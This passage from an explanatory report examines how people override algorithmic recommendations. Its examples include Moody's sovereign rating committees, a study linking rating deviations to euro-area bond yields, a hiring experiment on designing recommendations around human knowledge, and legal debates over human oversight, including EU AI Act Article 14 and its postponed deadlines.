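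| Africa | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Euro area | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Five English-speaking countries | +1.6 | +1.4 |

From the published scores alone, Moody's appears to have hardly used judgement on Latin America and Africa, because almost all of the gap arose earlier, mostly in the score for fiscal strength. So if analysts have already adjusted a model's result, publishing it reveals little about overrides unless readers can recalculate it from the raw figures.

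Part of the gap may come from how Lennkh and Moshammer reconstructed Moody's method rather than from judgement. They left out Moody's measures of banking risk and external vulnerability because they could not reproduce them. They also applied Moody's 2013 thresholds to earlier years, because Moody's had not published any before then.

The evidence is mixed on whether Moody's judgement predicted anything. Moody's was 10 percentage points more likely to upgrade a country in the following year if it had rated the country below its recalculated scorecard, and 4 points more likely to downgrade a country it had rated above the scorecard. Its ratings thus tended to move back towards the formula, which suggests that some of its departures were mistaken or out of date.

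On the other hand, the scorecard alone would have given much too high a rating to governments that later defaulted, including Greece and Argentina, so the committees were right to be stricter with them. But Moody's was also three to four notches stricter with its lowest-rated countries in general, even outside the periods around defaults. A better test would be whether, among countries with the same scorecard result, those that Moody's marked down defaulted more often.

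Its judgement was also harsher where government bond yields were higher. The committees may have been following the market, or they and investors may have been reacting to the same news. If the committees were following the market, investors who relied on the rating would have been relying on their own opinion.

In *Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union*, Afonso, Alves and colleagues (2026) studied how investors treat such departures. They predicted the three large agencies' ratings of EU members from eight figures, such as debt, inflation and government revenue, and counted the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the agencies' deviation. Across 19 euro-area countries from 1999 to 2024, a deviation of one notch in a country's favour went with a yield 0.52 percentage points lower relative to Germany's, and a predicted rating one notch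 higher went with a yield 0.51 points lower. After allowing for economic conditions in the previous year, the figure for deviations was 0.31 points, or €310 million a year on €100 billion of debt.

Investors do not seem to have discounted the part of the rating that the figures could not explain. That may have been reasonable, if the agencies knew something useful. But investors may also have known the same facts independently, or followed rules that tie their holdings to ratings, so Afonso and colleagues describe their results as associations.

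It is also doubtful how much of the deviation comes from judgement. The researchers argue that it must, because flexible machine-learning models can reproduce the ratings almost perfectly from the same eight figures. But if those figures determine nearly every rating, judgement can explain little, and much of the deviation must come from the simpler formula the researchers used to calculate it. If the models have instead memorised the data, their close fit is not evidence either way. Much of the study period also came before Moody's published its detailed scorecard in 2013, so the study cannot show whether disclosure changed investors' behaviour.

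### Designing recommendations for the people who will receive them

Designers can change the recommendation to account for overrides instead of restricting them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models a manager who either complies with a recommendation or ignores it and decides alone. The expected loss is therefore the loss from the recommendations when the manager complies, plus the loss from the manager's own decisions otherwise. Training an algorithm to be right as often as possible also optimizes it for cases where the manager will ignore it, even though its recommendations have no effect there.

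They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people, each of whom made 25 decisions. Participants could see which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales jobs and 40% of those for communications jobs.

The most accurate algorithm rejected only type A. It recommended hiring type E because at least half of these applicants were good, but only the engineers among them made this true. Most type E applicants for sales and communications were bad. A second algorithm, designed for those two jobs, recommended rejecting both type A and type E. It was wrong about type E engineers, but people already knew that every engineer was good and could overrule it.

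| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Algorithm designed for sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Most accurate algorithm, without people | 76.0% |

People made better decisions with the algorithm designed around their knowledge than with the most accurate algorithm, even though the first could not have outperformed the second by itself. With its help, they also outperformed the most accurate algorithm working alone. Withholding the recommendation for some personality types also improved decisions, though slightly less.

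The game was unusually favourable to this approach because participants knew exactly when to ignore the algorithm, were paid for correct answers and could see how personality and job were related to quality. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the clear gains came from the others.

The approach also depends on experts overriding the model because they have information the model lacks. If a rating committee is aiming for 15%, it will approve 15% whatever the recommendation. An agency could try to offset a habitual five-point discount by showing the committee 25% when its real estimate is 20%, but the committee might notice and subtract ten points. The agency would also need to store the real estimate to measure the overrides properly afterwards.

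### When the law requires a human

Many laws treat the right to override as a safeguard in itself. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defined that term precisely.

Green makes two objections. The first is that people are poor at overseeing algorithms and often follow wrong advice and override good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The second is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and shifts the blame from the managers who bought it to the employee who used it.

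Green's main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and relied on judges' discretion to correct them. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it doesn't change any sentences.

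The evidence for the first objection is a strong reason not to assume that oversight works. It is weaker evidence that oversight generally fails, since suppliers on Credit2B and Allegheny's hotline staff did improve on the scores they saw. The second objection is plausible, but Green supports it with examples that don't show how often a government would have rejected an algorithm if nobody had promised human oversight.

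He also points to European guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This turns the override rate into a target. An official could meet it by overriding some recommendations at random, which would make decisions worse while making oversight look more meaningful.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with experiments showing that staff can oversee it. Agencies would then seek approval from the public or an elected body. This process would take time. Because laboratory tests might miss habits that develop over years of use, Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring overrides after adoption.

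Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add a human carelessly. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is assuming that pairing a human with a machine will combine their strengths, when it can create new problems.

They explain why a human reviewer might be worth having even if accuracy does not improve, without arguing for or against human decisions in general. A reviewer may correct errors, keep a service running when the software fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, accept responsibility or slow the process down. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their objection, even if the answer stays the same. An override rate would be a poor measure of most of these roles.

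Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what role the human reviewer should play and to regulate the whole system around that role, as they do for railways and nuclear reactors. A reviewer meant to catch errors needs time, training and information the model lacks, and one meant to take responsibility needs real authority. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of how not to do this.

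Article 14 of the final Act is more specific than many of the policies Green studied. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

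The article gives people the ability to override, but doesn't require anyone to check whether their overrides improve decisions. A system with a clear display and a working override button could comply even if staff's overrides made decisions worse. Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough either, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on judging AI output critically and still followed bad advice.

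Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the Act's provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those used as safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028.

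The stand-alone group includes systems that screen job applicants or assess the creditworthiness of individuals. From December 2027, a European bank that scores consumers with such a system will have to ensure that staff can override it. If the bank also uses those scores to calculate its capital, banking rules already require it to record the overrides and assess how well they worked.
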